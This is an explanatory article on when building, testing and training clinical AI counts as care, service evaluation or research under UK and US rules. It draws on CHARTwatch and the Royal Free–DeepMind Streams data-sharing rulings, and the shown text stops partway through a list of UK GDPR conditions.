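# When building and testing a clinical AI system counts as care and when as research

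## What is the difference between care, service evaluation and research?

Clinical AI systems are programs that use patient data to help diagnose, predict or treat illness. Hospitals and companies train them on patient records, test them on current patients and keep checking them after release. UK and US rules sort this work into classes, which determine who must consent, who reviews the work and which data the team may use. *Direct care*, also called individual care, is activity by health professionals to diagnose, treat or care for an identified patient. *Research* is a systematic attempt to produce generalisable knowledge, meaning findings meant to hold beyond the place and patients under study. Service evaluation and quality improvement fall between the two and concern the service itself. *Service evaluation*, a UK term, assesses what standard an existing service achieves, without seeking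 knowledge for use elsewhere. *Quality improvement*, a mainly US term, means making systematic local changes, with measurement, to improve a service.

AI fits these classes awkwardly because one system goes through several kinds of activity in turn. CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, is a well-documented example. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it. They trained the model on general medicine ward admissions between April 2011 and December 2019 to predict which patients would deteriorate, chiefly by dying in hospital or moving to intensive care. In November 2019 they began silent testing, which means running a model on current patients' data while hiding its output from the clinicians treating them. They planned to test for four months, but the pandemic extended this by six. The testing exposed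 unreliable database connections, so the team dropped medication records and nurses' notes from the model's inputs.

Live testing started in August 2020 with two of the ward's seven medical teams. In live testing, a model's output reaches clinicians or patients while its safety or benefit is still being assessed. By 20 October every team had the alerts. The next stage was post-deployment monitoring, which means checking a system's performance and harms after it has entered routine use. Over the first 19 months the model scored 0.76, compared with 0.79 in the silent test, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Monitoring also covered how often staff measured vital signs every four hours after an alert, as the hospital's protocol required. The weekly average rose from 65% in the first months to 74% by early 2022.

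Canadian law governed that project, but a British or American hospital would have to classify each of the same stages. If training is research, data scientists from outside the care team may need each patient's explicit consent, or official permission to proceed without it, before they see confidential records. A live pilot that counts as research normally goes to an ethics committee (a Research Ethics Committee in the UK, an institutional review board in the US) before it starts. If monitoring is research too, the hospital may need approval to keep checking a tool its nurses already rely on.

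*Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of British specialists in AI and data governance. Participants said that institutions differed over whether local checks before routine use, and audits afterwards, were research, routine care or something else. One participant said that a first-in-human drug study was easier to run than an evaluation of an AI product that already had full market approval.

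### The Belmont distinction

The usual starting point is *The Belmont Report* of 1979, which is still on the website of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It came from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress created in 1974 and directed to consider, among other things, where research ends and accepted medical practice begins. The Commission wanted to draw this boundary so that people would know which activities ought to undergo review.

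The Belmont Report defines practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and permit conclusions, and so to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Research usually follows a formal protocol that sets out an objective and the procedures for reaching it. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the activity, so the same blood test or risk score can be part of either practice or research.

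The Commission also said that departing from standard practice does not by itself make a clinician's work research, and that the fact that a procedure is new or untested "does not automatically place it in the category of research". A hospital that switches on an unfamiliar alert because it expects its patients to do better could rely on that sentence, but the Commission added that radically new procedures should become the object of formal research at an early stage, to find out whether they are safe and effective, and that medical practice committees have a responsibility to insist on this. When an activity combines practice and research, the Commission held that "any element of research" is enough to require review.

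These two definitions leave a gap. Practice is meant to benefit an individual patient and research is meant to produce general knowledge, so a project that measures how quickly nurses on one ward respond to alerts, for that ward's own use, is neither. Much of the later guidance is an attempt to fill this gap, although some bioethicists think it is a mistake to draw a boundary between practice and research.

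### The Health Research Authority's categories

The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA, 2017), which runs the ethics review service for NHS research, distinguishes research, service evaluation and clinical audit in a one-page table. Research is the attempt to derive "generalisable or transferable new knowledge" with scientifically sound methods. Service evaluation answers the question "What standard does this service achieve?" and clinical audit answers "Does this service reach a predetermined standard?" *Understanding the difference between research and non-research activities*, the HRA's guidance for organisations adopting AI, adds service improvement or development, which is the search for ways to raise a service's quality.

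Counting how many CHARTwatch alerts led staff to check vital signs every four hours, as the protocol required, is an example of an audit. Measuring how often the alerts on that ward are right, without comparing the result to a target, is service evaluation. Adjusting the alert rules after staff complain is service improvement. A study of whether such alerts save lives in hospitals generally would be research.

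The HRA also says that service evaluation and audit may involve an intervention only if it is already in use and the professional and patient chose it beforehand. Neither may allocate patients to a treatment or randomise them. The guidance for adopters has a stricter phrase, "well established within a service", and an alert in its second week on the ward is not well established in any ordinary sense.

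The table reproduces the definition of research in the UK Policy Framework for Health and Social Care Research, whose footnotes rule out several grounds for claiming that a project is not research. A project counts as attempting to produce generalisable findings if it deliberately uses methods meant to yield findings that apply in other settings, even if nobody can tell until later whether they do. "New" knowledge includes new knowledge about existing treatments. A project that fails to meet the definition because it is badly designed is still not exempt. The framework also covers projects that don't change anyone's treatment, so a team that only uses old records can still be doing research. A project's intentions can also change, and the HRA warns adopters that what started as service evaluation may later become research and require approvals.

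These categories don't rank projects by how much ethical attention they need. In the HRA's *Is my project research?* (2025), its director of approvals, Janet Messer, called service evaluation perhaps the best example of an activity that looks like research but isn't. She argued that it should not go to NHS ethics committees because it is a normal part of managing a health service, the health and care teams are accountable for it, and committees could not sensibly review every instance.

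### The two US definitions

American law defines research but has no such set of named categories. Quality improvement is mostly whatever falls outside that definition. The definition is in the Common Rule, the regulation on human research that US federal agencies share. *Definitions for purposes of this policy* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation," that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

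The words "development, testing, and evaluation" matter for AI because engineers would use them to describe building software. A developer therefore cannot argue that its work falls outside the rule because it is only development or only testing. The phrase about design still excludes some software work. A hospital that develops, tests and evaluates an alert purely for its own wards does not meet the definition, but it would if it took the same steps to establish whether alerts of this kind work.

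The University of Washington's *Is it Research?* tells staff that a project designed to produce generalisable knowledge can count as research even if it never produces any, and that the project's size is irrelevant. Intending to publish is not enough to make a project research, according to HHS's answers to common questions about quality improvement, because people also publish accounts of non-research work.

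According to HHS, a group of affiliated hospitals is not doing research when it adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks charts to see whether errors have fallen as expected. A project may be research if it introduces an untested clinical intervention both to improve care and to collect outcome data as scientific evidence of how well it works. Most new clinical AI looks more like the second example, at least until there is good evidence that it works.

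The Common Rule does not apply to all research. HHS advises asking four questions in order: whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether an exemption applies, and whether HHS supports the work or the institution's written assurance to the government covers it. Research on existing records involves human subjects only if the investigators can readily tell whose records they are. A company that uses its own money to train a model on records it cannot trace to anyone can therefore be doing research as the rule defines it, yet have no obligations under the rule.

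The US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), draws the line differently. The privacy rule's *Definitions*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), repeat the Common Rule's definition of research almost word for word. They also define "health care operations", a class of internal activity that includes quality assessment and improvement, provided that "the obtaining of generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose" of any resulting studies. The Common Rule has no such test of primary purpose. A hospital project that aims mainly at local improvement and secondarily at general knowledge could therefore be operations under HIPAA and research under the Common Rule.

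### What the definitions test for

Four separate tests run through these texts: the purpose of the work, its design, the novelty of the intervention, and who stands to benefit.

Purpose is the most important criterion, but the texts treat mixed purposes in incompatible ways. The Belmont Report calls for review of any activity that has an element of research. The HRA's table limits service evaluation to projects conducted "solely" to define or judge current care. *Defining Research*, an older NHS leaflet, instead told staff to judge the primary aim, which is also HIPAA's approach. Suppose a hospital pilots an alert mainly to prevent deaths on its own wards and partly to learn whether such alerts work elsewhere. The pilot could fall outside research under a primary-aim test, but not under the stricter tests. AI teams usually have mixed aims, so this difference in wording probably explains much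 of the disagreement between institutions.

Reviewers can't observe a team's intention directly, so they look at the project's design. In the UK, any project that randomises patients between treatments counts as research. American reviewers weigh more features. *How to Determine if a Project Is Human Subjects Research* (Bass and Maloy, 2020) associates research with control groups, randomisation and a fixed protocol, and quality improvement with rapid cycles in which the team changes the intervention as it learns. CHARTwatch had both kinds of feature. The team tested a finished model on data it had held back, as a researcher would, but a committee met weekly during the pilot to refine how staff should respond to alerts.

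The Belmont commissioners denied that newness makes something research, but later guidance gives it more weight. The NHS leaflet excludes from audit and service evaluation any intervention "without a firm basis of support in the clinical or health community", and Bass and Maloy advise that a project testing new medical software is likely to be human subjects research. The HHS example of the untested intervention reconciles the two positions fairly well, since it requires both novelty and the collection of outcome data as scientific evidence. On that reading, newness suggests a research purpose because, when nobody knows whether a tool works, measuring its effects is likely to produce knowledge that others want.

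Who benefits from a project is the weakest guide to whether it is research or quality improvement. Bass and Maloy say that quality improvement benefits patients, staff and the institution, while research benefits the clinician, the researcher and the scientific community, and only occasionally the subject. Yet they concede that patients in a quality improvement project may not benefit directly either. They also treat outside sponsorship, and key staff with no continuing role in the patients' care, as signs that a project may be research. Both are common when a company supplies the software. Benefit is much more useful for identifying direct care, which must be meant to help an identified patient. For example, a patient who left hospital in 2012 gets no treatment from a model trained on their record in 2019.

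### What each class triggers

In the UK, the distinction matters most for consent to share information. Implied consent, which is inferred from a patient's seeking care, allows confidential information to be shared for that patient's direct care if the patient would reasonably expect it. NHSX's *Consent and confidential patient information*, guidance from the NHS's former digital unit, summarises this condition as "no surprises". Beyond direct care, the guidance allows implied consent only for local clinical audit by staff who were involved in the patients' care. For other purposes, the holder of the records should first check whether anonymous data would be enough. If not, it normally needs explicit consent. If asking patients is impracticable, it can apply for "section 251 support", a statutory permission that lifts the duty of confidentiality for a stated use. UK regulators rejected implied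 consent as a basis for testing Streams, a kidney-injury alert app, on patients' records.

Research using data from NHS organisations needs HRA approval even if the data are anonymous, as the HRA tells developers in *Step 5* of its guidance on AI regulation. In *What approvals and decisions do I need?* the HRA notes that a non-research project using patient data without consent may still need a recommendation from the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which examines requests for section 251 support.

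The Common Rule requires informed consent for research by default, but a review board can waive it when the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study could not practicably proceed otherwise. HIPAA also requires a signed authorisation. *What HIPAA Includes in Its Definition of Research (45 CFR 164.501)*, a summary by the compliance vendor Accountable, lists the alternatives to authorisation, including a waiver by a review board and a "limited data set" without direct identifiers.

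| Class | Consent | Committee review | Basis for using records | Who answers for the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct care, UK | Implied | None | UK GDPR: public task; provision of health care | Each care provider, as data controller |
| Direct care, US | No HIPAA authorisation | None | HIPAA: treatment | The provider, as "covered entity" |
| Service evaluation or audit, UK | Implied for local audit by the care team; otherwise explicit, unless data are anonymous or section 251 applies | No NHS ethics committee; local governance | UK GDPR: public task; management of health services | Each care provider, as data controller |
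| Quality improvement, US | No research consent or HIPAA authorisation | None under the Common Rule | HIPAA: health care operations | The provider, as "covered entity" |
| Research, UK | Explicit for confidential data leaving the care team, unless section 251 applies | Usually a Research Ethics Committee; HRA approval for NHS data | UK GDPR: scientific research | The sponsor, as data controller |
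| Research, US | Informed consent, unless waived or exempt | Institutional review board, unless exempt or outside the Common Rule | HIPAA: authorisation, waiver or limited data set | The provider, for what it discloses |

The differences in the last column affect how much paperwork a project needs. A data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it must write a data protection impact assessment for a risky project. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a research project has one sponsor and therefore one assessment, however many hospitals contribute data. If the same hospitals run the project as service evaluation or clinical use, each hospital is a controller and must write its own assessment, so the lighter class can involve more paperwork. HIPAA has no data controller, and its duties fall on the provider or insurer that holds the record and on their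 contractors.

### Why one project can get several answers

Four bodies of rules apply when deciding whether a project is research, and each depends on different facts. Confidentiality depends on who will see the information and whether the patient agreed to this or would expect it. Data protection law depends on the purpose of using personal data and the legal basis for it. Research governance depends on whether the project attempts to produce generalisable knowledge. Device law depends on whether the project is a clinical investigation, which is a study with human subjects of a device's safety, performance or effectiveness. The US version, which Marshall University sets beside the Common Rule for its staff, defines research as "any experiment that involves a test article" and one or more people, whether or not it seeks generalisable knowledge.

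The word "consent" causes similar trouble. NHSX says that implied consent exists only in the common law of confidentiality. The UK GDPR, the main data protection statute, requires consent to be a clear affirmative act. The Information Commissioner has strongly recommended that health organisations not rely on this kind of consent, because patients who need care are rarely free to refuse. A hospital may therefore need a patient's consent under confidentiality law while using a different legal basis for the same record under the UK GDPR.

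A company might train a deterioration alert on NHS records before bringing it to market. In *Step 5*, the HRA says it would "very likely" deem such development research. The same page reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, would see it as commercial product development rather than research, with a lawful basis such as legitimate interests. The HRA holds that the two definitions do not conflict because they serve different obligations. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the HRA also describes its own definition as the narrower of the two, yet here it covers a project that the ICO's definition excludes.

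The law has changed since the HRA first gave that account. Section 67 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, defines scientific research for data protection purposes. The definition covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", commercial or not, and expressly includes "technological development or demonstration" that fits the description. Training a commercial model may now qualify, but how much of this training does will depend partly on how the regulator, the ICO, interprets the definition. The ICO (2026) consulted on revised criteria until 5 May. The older account was still on the HRA's page in August.

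Parts of a single project can also be classified and reviewed differently. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the protocol for an evaluation of AI in NHS chest imaging, says that the team used the HRA's online decision tool and consulted its research office. The team classed the staff interviews, quantitative analysis and economic work as service evaluation, which a university ethics committee approved. The interviews with patients and carers went to an NHS Research Ethics Committee.

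In the UK, the organisation that manages a project decides whether it is care, service evaluation or research. The HRA has a decision tool for this and treats the result as authoritative if the answers entered are correct. The tool's categories were not designed with AI in mind. In its May 2026 *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research*, the HRA commits to revising the tool by 2028 so that developers can see which AI activities are research.

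## Why did UK regulators decide that testing the Streams app was not direct care?

Streams is a phone app that alerts clinicians when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, built it with clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London. In 2015 the trust decided that the project was direct care and shared patients' records on that basis. Two national officials later concluded that this was a mistake. Much of their correspondence with the trust, which explains their reasoning, is public.

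### What the trust shared and what the app did with it

On 30 September 2015 the trust signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the agreement covered about 1.6 million identifiable partial patient records, which DeepMind began processing for clinical safety testing on 18 November. Sprintlaw's *Selected cases* explains that the records covered anyone who had attended the trust's hospitals, or whose blood its laboratories had tested, in the five years to 29 September 2015. They included results of tests ordered by GPs, so some patients may never have been to the hospitals.

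Streams used no machine learning at this stage. Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, explained in *Request for information* (Royal Free Hospital, 2016), a letter of 1 July, that the app ran an algorithm NHS England had introduced for all hospitals in 2014. The algorithm compares a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, with a baseline from that patient's results over the previous year. Royal Free London later said publicly that the app "does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning technologies". Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, recorded the same thing after questioning both organisations. Her summary of that meeting, *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel* (Caldicott, 2016), mentions improving on the national algorithm only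 as a long-term ambition.

The trust and DeepMind planned to research new algorithms in a separate project. They had applied for ethics approval in November 2015, and Powis said in July 2016 that they were awaiting further approvals and had not started. He promised that the research would use anonymised or pseudonymised data. The Streams dispute was therefore about testing ordinary rule-based software on identifiable records. It still matters for AI because the officials' reasoning did not depend on how the software generated its alerts.

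The national algorithm needs one year of creatinine results, but the trust shared five years of much broader information, including other test results and coded diagnoses and procedures. Powis said that a clinician who receives an alert wants context, such as whether the patient has had kidney injuries or a transplant before. Streams would show this history beside the alert. He said that nobody used the older data to improve the app or to train anything.

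Trust staff, with technical support from DeepMind, tested a prototype for three days in December 2015, seven in February 2016 and three in May. They checked the wireless connection, how easy the app was to use in practice, and whether the details it displayed matched those in the hospital's existing systems. Streams went into live use in January 2017.

### The trust's case for direct care

The trust had classed the whole project as direct care, so it treated patients' consent as implied. Its privacy notice told patients that the trust shared information with other organisations, including some outside the NHS, to provide care. The notice did not name DeepMind or describe the project.

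Powis defended the classification on the grounds that Streams would give a clinician timely information about the patient in front of them, unlike tools that search a population's records for trends or serve researchers. He added that DeepMind was only a data processor, a contractor that handles data on the instructions of the organisation responsible for it. All of this fairly describes the finished app, but in the same letter Powis stressed that the hospital was not using Streams and that clinicians would not rely on it until safety testing was complete.

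That clarification badly weakened the trust's argument. Caldicott had left the May meeting believing that a limited number of clinicians already had the app as part of a pilot. A pilot in which doctors acted on the alerts would have been much easier to describe as care.

### The Guardian's letters

Caldicott began asking questions in May 2016, shortly after *New Scientist* reported the scale of the data transfer. She had no statutory powers at the time.

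Caldicott gave no ruling in her letter of 26 August. With *Request for information* (Caldicott, 2016), she enclosed an exchange with Julian Huppert, who wrote for a panel of independent reviewers that DeepMind had appointed. The panel had considered whether Streams was direct care and found "an unhelpful grey area", because the app stored data on many people to have a baseline for each of them if they came back. Huppert suggested a third category between direct and indirect care, with stronger requirements such as access logs and notification of patients.

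Caldicott did not take up the suggestion and replied with the definition from her 2013 review of information governance, under which direct care concerns the illness of "an identified individual" and extends to local audits that check whether care is safe and good. The wording about audit would have given the trust only a weak argument that its testing was direct care. A safety test is a kind of assurance, but an audit checks care that patients are receiving, and nobody was yet receiving care through Streams.

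By October she had reached a view. In *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (National Data Guardian, 2016), a letter to the Information Commissioner, she reasoned from what Powis had told her. Clinicians had not yet used the app to provide direct care, so implied consent for direct care was not an appropriate legal basis for sharing the data. She listed other problems too:

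- The trust had made too little effort to inform patients or to let them object.
- The published contract read in places like an agreement between two organisations that each controlled the data, and so lacked some of the controls a processor's contract needs.
- The contract did not mention the GP blood results, although the GPs were responsible for that data.
- The trust should have assessed the privacy risks at the start.

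The National Data Guardian proposed asking the trust to consider retrieving the records and suspending its monthly updates to DeepMind. She sent the same list to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), with her opinion that Streams was a medical device and should not be deployed until it met the rules for medical devices.

In December 2016, the month after the trust and DeepMind replaced their agreement, Caldicott set out a more general position in a letter to Powis. *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (National Data Guardian, 2016) states that work to develop new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the technology will eventually be used for direct care. She added that implied consent also depends on the sharing being in line with people's reasonable expectations, and that this sharing had not been.

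Powis (2016) replied within a week that she had misunderstood, and that the trust had used patient information only to test Streams, never to develop it. But in July he had described the same tests as having "a focus on refining the design and functionality of the application", which many engineers would call development.

Caldicott accepted the correction but did not change her conclusion. In a letter of 20 February 2017, quoted in ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*, she wrote that the purpose of the transfer was to test Streams "and not for the provision of direct care to patients". The letter became public in May, when Sky News obtained it. medConfidential, a privacy campaign group that had complained to the regulators, reproduced the central passage in a press release that accused DeepMind of copying the records unlawfully. In that passage, Caldicott wrote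 that Streams "could not be relied upon for patient care" because it was still being tested, and that any part it played in care would have been "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer".

### How her argument works

Caldicott made one argument about whether the testing was care at all and another about what patients would expect. Either could hold even if the other failed.

A tool contributes to a patient's care when somebody treating the patient can act on what it shows, and nobody was supposed to act on Streams during the tests. This argument is most convincing for the great majority of the 1.6 million patients, who were not in the hospital on any of the thirteen test days. It is weaker for those who were, because a doctor would surely have treated a kidney injury that the prototype revealed and the ward had missed. The words "limited and secondary" allow for that possibility.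 Caldicott needed to show only that helping patients was not the main reason for moving the records, even if testing could also help them. In effect she applied a primary-purpose test, which is more lenient than the Belmont Report's rule that any element of research calls for review, and the trust still failed it.

The trust's best argument was that testing was a necessary step towards care. Caldicott rejected this because intending to use a tool for care later does not make the earlier work care. She was right, because almost all medical research and product development aims to treat patients eventually. If that aim were enough, implied consent would cover most of it.

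The argument about expectations would apply even if testing did count as care, because implied consent covers only sharing that the patient would reasonably expect. The trust's press statement quoted David Myers, a patient governor with long-term kidney disease, who said he would expect any new service to be thoroughly tested before use. Many patients would probably agree, but expecting a hospital to test its software is different from expecting it to give a Google company five years of their records, and the trust had not told patients it was doing this. Better notices might have changed what patients expected, but the testing still would not have counted as care.

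### The Commissioner's ruling

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, announced her decision on 3 July 2017. Caldicott had advised her on confidentiality, which mattered because data protection law requires processing to be lawful, and that includes respecting any duty of confidence. Because the trust could not rely on implied consent, it also had difficulty justifying its processing under the Data Protection Act 1998.

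The law firm note *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2017) lists breaches of at least four of the Act's eight principles. Denham rejected the claim that the processing was for direct care, which left the trust without a proper legal basis. She also found that the trust had not adequately told patients about the test. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Royal Free* (2017), she said that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used in this way. Patients who did not know about the processing also could not use their legal right to object to it.

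In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, Denham wrote that she was not convinced that the trust needed to hand over 1.6 million records for a test, or that doing so was proportionate. Powis had argued that without a full history, Streams might fail to show a clinician something important, and a patient might come to avoidable harm. However, he had said that this risk would arise "once Streams is fully deployed". His argument was therefore a much stronger reason for a live system to hold the records than for using them in a thirteen-day test of a prototype.

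Denham also criticised the trust for carrying out its privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the data. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) conceded on DeepMind's behalf that the 2015 contract "could have been much more detailed". They also admitted that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data and had thought of its work as technology for clinicians, without treating it as accountable to patients.

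The trust signed an undertaking, a formal promise that the Commissioner can accept but has no statutory power to impose. It agreed to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, set out how it would meet its duty of confidence in those trials, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an audit. Denham could fine organisations up to £500,000 for breaking the Act, but she did not fine the trust. medConfidential had demanded that the trust delete the records, but she did not order this either. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* reports that the undertaking allowed Streams to keep using the data while the trust corrected the failings. It also quotes Denham's letter to the trust, in which she accepted that DeepMind was a data processor. This settled one of Caldicott's doubts in the trust's favour, but it also made the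 trust responsible for the failings.

### Could the trust have tested Streams lawfully?

The trust replied that it had a duty to test. "No responsible hospital would ever deploy a system that hadn't been thoroughly tested," its spokesperson said, adding that the NHS routinely uses real patient data to check new systems. Powis had earlier cited an NHS safety standard for health software and said a hospital had to test a new system on live data before authorising it for clinical use.

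Caldicott's February letter, as the trust quoted it, said that she and her panel "entirely accept the importance of careful clinical safety testing". She and the trust disagreed over whether a duty to test carries with it permission to share confidential records. It does not, but the trust had identified a real problem. On Caldicott's view, the hospital cannot use implied consent to test a system until clinicians can rely on it, which they cannot do until somebody has tested it.

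One alternative was for the trust to ask patients for explicit consent. Streams raised alerts only for inpatients and people in the emergency department, so staff could have asked some of them on the test days. Very ill patients, who are among the most likely to have kidney injury, may be unable to answer, but checking that the app displays the right blood results does not require a representative sample.

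Invented or anonymised records would have been enough to check the arithmetic behind the alerts. The trust also needed to confirm that the app showed the right name, ward and consultant for a real person, and those records would have been less useful for that.

The trust could also have applied for section 251 support, the statutory permission to use confidential information without consent when asking for it is impracticable. An application would have taken time, and the trust would have had to justify the number of records. Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, made the law sound stricter in *Communication, expectations, innovation*, her public statement on the day of the ruling. She wrote that a laudable aim is not enough to allow the sharing of patients' identifiable data "without asking them first". That is true of an aim by itself, but section 251 support can allow such sharing.

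So Caldicott's argument leaves lawful ways to test, but it is less clear how it handles the moment of launch. A system like Streams needs each patient's history before its first real alert, so the hospital must load the records while the app is, strictly speaking, not yet providing care. Her rule, as worded, also applies to small checks that patients would hardly object to, such as a nurse comparing a new screen with the old one for the patients on her own ward. Caldicott's argument about expectations could distinguish that check from a transfer of 1.6 million records, but her argument about reliance could not.

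### What the rulings left open

Neither official said that the testing was research. Hugh Montgomery, a consultant to the DeepMind project, had insisted on BBC radio in May 2016 that "this isn't research". He was probably right under the Health Research Authority's definition, because checking that an app displays one hospital's data correctly is not an attempt to produce generalisable knowledge. The trust wrongly treated the work as care, when it was neither care nor research. Huppert had proposed a category for such work, but nobody created it.

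More than a year after her ruling, Denham (2018) wrote in *Common law duty of confidentiality* that she knew of no guidance that specifically addressed how health organisations could avoid breaching confidence when they introduced technology like Streams.

The officials did not fault live use either, as the trust pointed out, but that did not mean they had approved it. In October 2017 a policy officer at the Information Commissioner's Office emailed Caldicott's staff to ask whether implied consent could cover the live app. She was concerned that most of the more than a million people in the system would never have a decision made about their own care as a result. Only those who came back to the hospital and had a blood test would benefit. Caldicott's office, the National Data Guardian, which later released the emails, gave informal advice by telephone.

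Caldicott raised a similar concern in 2018, when she compared Streams to risk stratification for case finding. In that process, the NHS analyses the records of a whole local population to find the few people who should be offered care. Her staff explained in 2019 that this work relies on section 251 support, even though its purpose is direct care for the people it finds. They added that organisations should consider whether they can exclude patients who have a minimal chance of being selected. If the comparison holds, a hospital may need more than implied consent to keep everyone's records in a live alerting system.

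### The audit and its "clinician conscience" test

The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit that the undertaking required, and the trust published it in June 2018. The audit made modest recommendations about DeepMind. *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) lists three: adding a contract clause obliging DeepMind to warn the trust if its instructions seemed to break data protection law, continuing checks on staff with remote access, and ending an old memorandum of understanding.

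The audit was more contentious on confidentiality. Linklaters argued that sharing data breaches confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. It also argued that testing Streams was part of direct care because its only purpose was eventually to care for patients. Both officials had rejected the view that testing was direct care a year earlier.

Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, replied in a letter to Denham that the patient's point of view should decide the matter (National Data Guardian, 2018). The audit relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, a case from 2000, but Caldicott pointed out that the case concerned anonymised information and that the court decided it before the Human Rights Act came into force. She argued that more recent judgments were based on what the patient could reasonably expect. She also rejected the audit's claim that a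 breach requires detriment to the patient beyond the loss of privacy.

Her objections to *Source Informatics* are good, and a test of professional conscience would let the people who want to share data decide when sharing is acceptable. But only a court could settle the disagreement. She acknowledged that she could not rule on the common law and that there was little case law on the limits of implied consent.

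### Why *Prismall v Google* failed

A court case about Streams did not settle whether testing the app was direct care. Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind, but not the trust, for misuse of private information. He sued on behalf of the roughly 1.6 million people whose records the trust had transferred (Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024). The High Court ended the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on 11 December 2024 in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (Court of Appeal, 2024).

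Prismall's claim was difficult because he brought it as a representative action, in which one person sues for a whole class without each member taking part. Every member must have the "same interest" in the claim, but medical records differ enormously. One person's file might disclose a psychiatric history, while another's might show only a single routine blood test. To give everyone the same interest, Prismall had to argue only from what all 1.6 million members had in common. Evans (2024) notes in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* that a claim reduced to its lowest common denominator in this way may have no real prospect of success.

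According to Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action*, the court held that not every member of the class had a realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy in their records, or an interference serious enough to support a legal claim. The judges said that a representative claim of this kind "is always going to be very difficult to bring".

Caldicott and the court both used the phrase "reasonable expectation", but they asked different questions, so the result does not contradict her. She asked whether patients in general would expect the trust to use their records for testing, while the court asked whether each of 1.6 million people, including the person whose file revealed the least, could realistically claim that the information was private. A patient with a sensitive record could still sue alone, as the lawyer Kate Scott told City AM in *Court rejects appeal in data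 privacy class action against Google*, though Scott questioned whether the damages would be large enough.

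## When is training a model on patient records research?

Training a clinical model means adjusting it until its predictions match what happened to past patients. Caldicott's view that developing new technology cannot be direct care applies even more clearly to training than to the Streams tests, because most of those patients left hospital long ago. NHS England's guidance page for patients and staff, *Artificial Intelligence*, also describes training as "a purpose beyond your individual care", since the data help "the care of many others in the future".

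Training a model on patient records is either research or work on the service itself, depending mostly on who is building the model and why. Suppose a hospital, a university and a company each train an alert that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate. The hospital wants to use it on its own wards, the university wants to publish it and the company wants to sell it.

| Who trains the model | England | United States |
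|---|---|---|
| A hospital, for its own wards | Service improvement if it wants only local results; research if it wants results that apply elsewhere | Health care operations; also research if the design aims at generalisable knowledge |
| A university, to publish | Research | Research, but often without "human subjects", or exempt |
| A company, to sell a product | Very likely research for the HRA; for data protection, it depends on the 2025 Act's definition | Often research by definition, but usually outside the Common Rule if the company pays for it and works alone |

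### How England classes the three projects

The university's project is the easy one. It seeks findings that other hospitals can use, which is what the HRA means by research.

The company's project is also research. The HRA's *Step 5* guide, on an NHS website for developers, lists pre-market work that could be research, including producing evidence that a design is workable and "testing, training or validating a technology in a live health environment". A product for sale has to work in hospitals that the company has never seen, so the company needs transferable knowledge even if it never publishes any. Moving a marketed tool from a hospital to a care home could also be research, as could using it on a population missing from its training data.

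The hospital's project is harder to classify. Read literally, the example about training in a live health environment covers it. But the guide's definition depends on an intention to derive generalisable or transferable knowledge, and this hospital only wants an alert that suits its own wards. Its engineers would say they want the model to "generalise", but they mean that it should work on patients it was not trained on, including next year's patients on the same ward. The HRA means findings that apply in other settings, and only the intention to produce those makes the work research.

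So the hospital can reasonably classify training the model as service improvement. That becomes difficult to defend if the hospital plans to offer the model to neighbouring trusts, or if it compares several algorithms to learn which predicts deterioration best. If it later retrains the model on data collected while the model was in use, it has to consider again whether the training is research.

### Approvals and section 251 support

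Research teams apply for their approvals through one online system, the Integrated Research Application System. According to the NHS guide, developers may need HRA approval even when they don't need review by an ethics committee.

Researchers outside the direct care team need to take a further step to use identifiable records. NHS England accepts that asking each patient for consent is likely to be impractical for AI because of the number of patients involved, and directs developers to the Confidentiality Advisory Group for section 251 support. The group considers whether the use is in the public interest, how necessary each piece of information is, and how the work will improve care. It then advises the HRA, which decides on research applications, or the Secretary of State for Health, who decides on the others.

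The second kind of application matters to the hospital in the example because its data scientists are probably not part of the team that treats the patients. Classing the project as service improvement spares the hospital the research approvals, but the data scientists would still need anonymous records, consent or section 251 support to meet the duty of confidentiality.

Support under section 251 deals only with confidentiality, and the team must also satisfy the UK GDPR, which restricts the use of health data to listed conditions. NHS England's guidance matches three of them to AI projects:

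- Condition 9(2)(h), for care, generally applies when the data inform a professional's decision about an individual.
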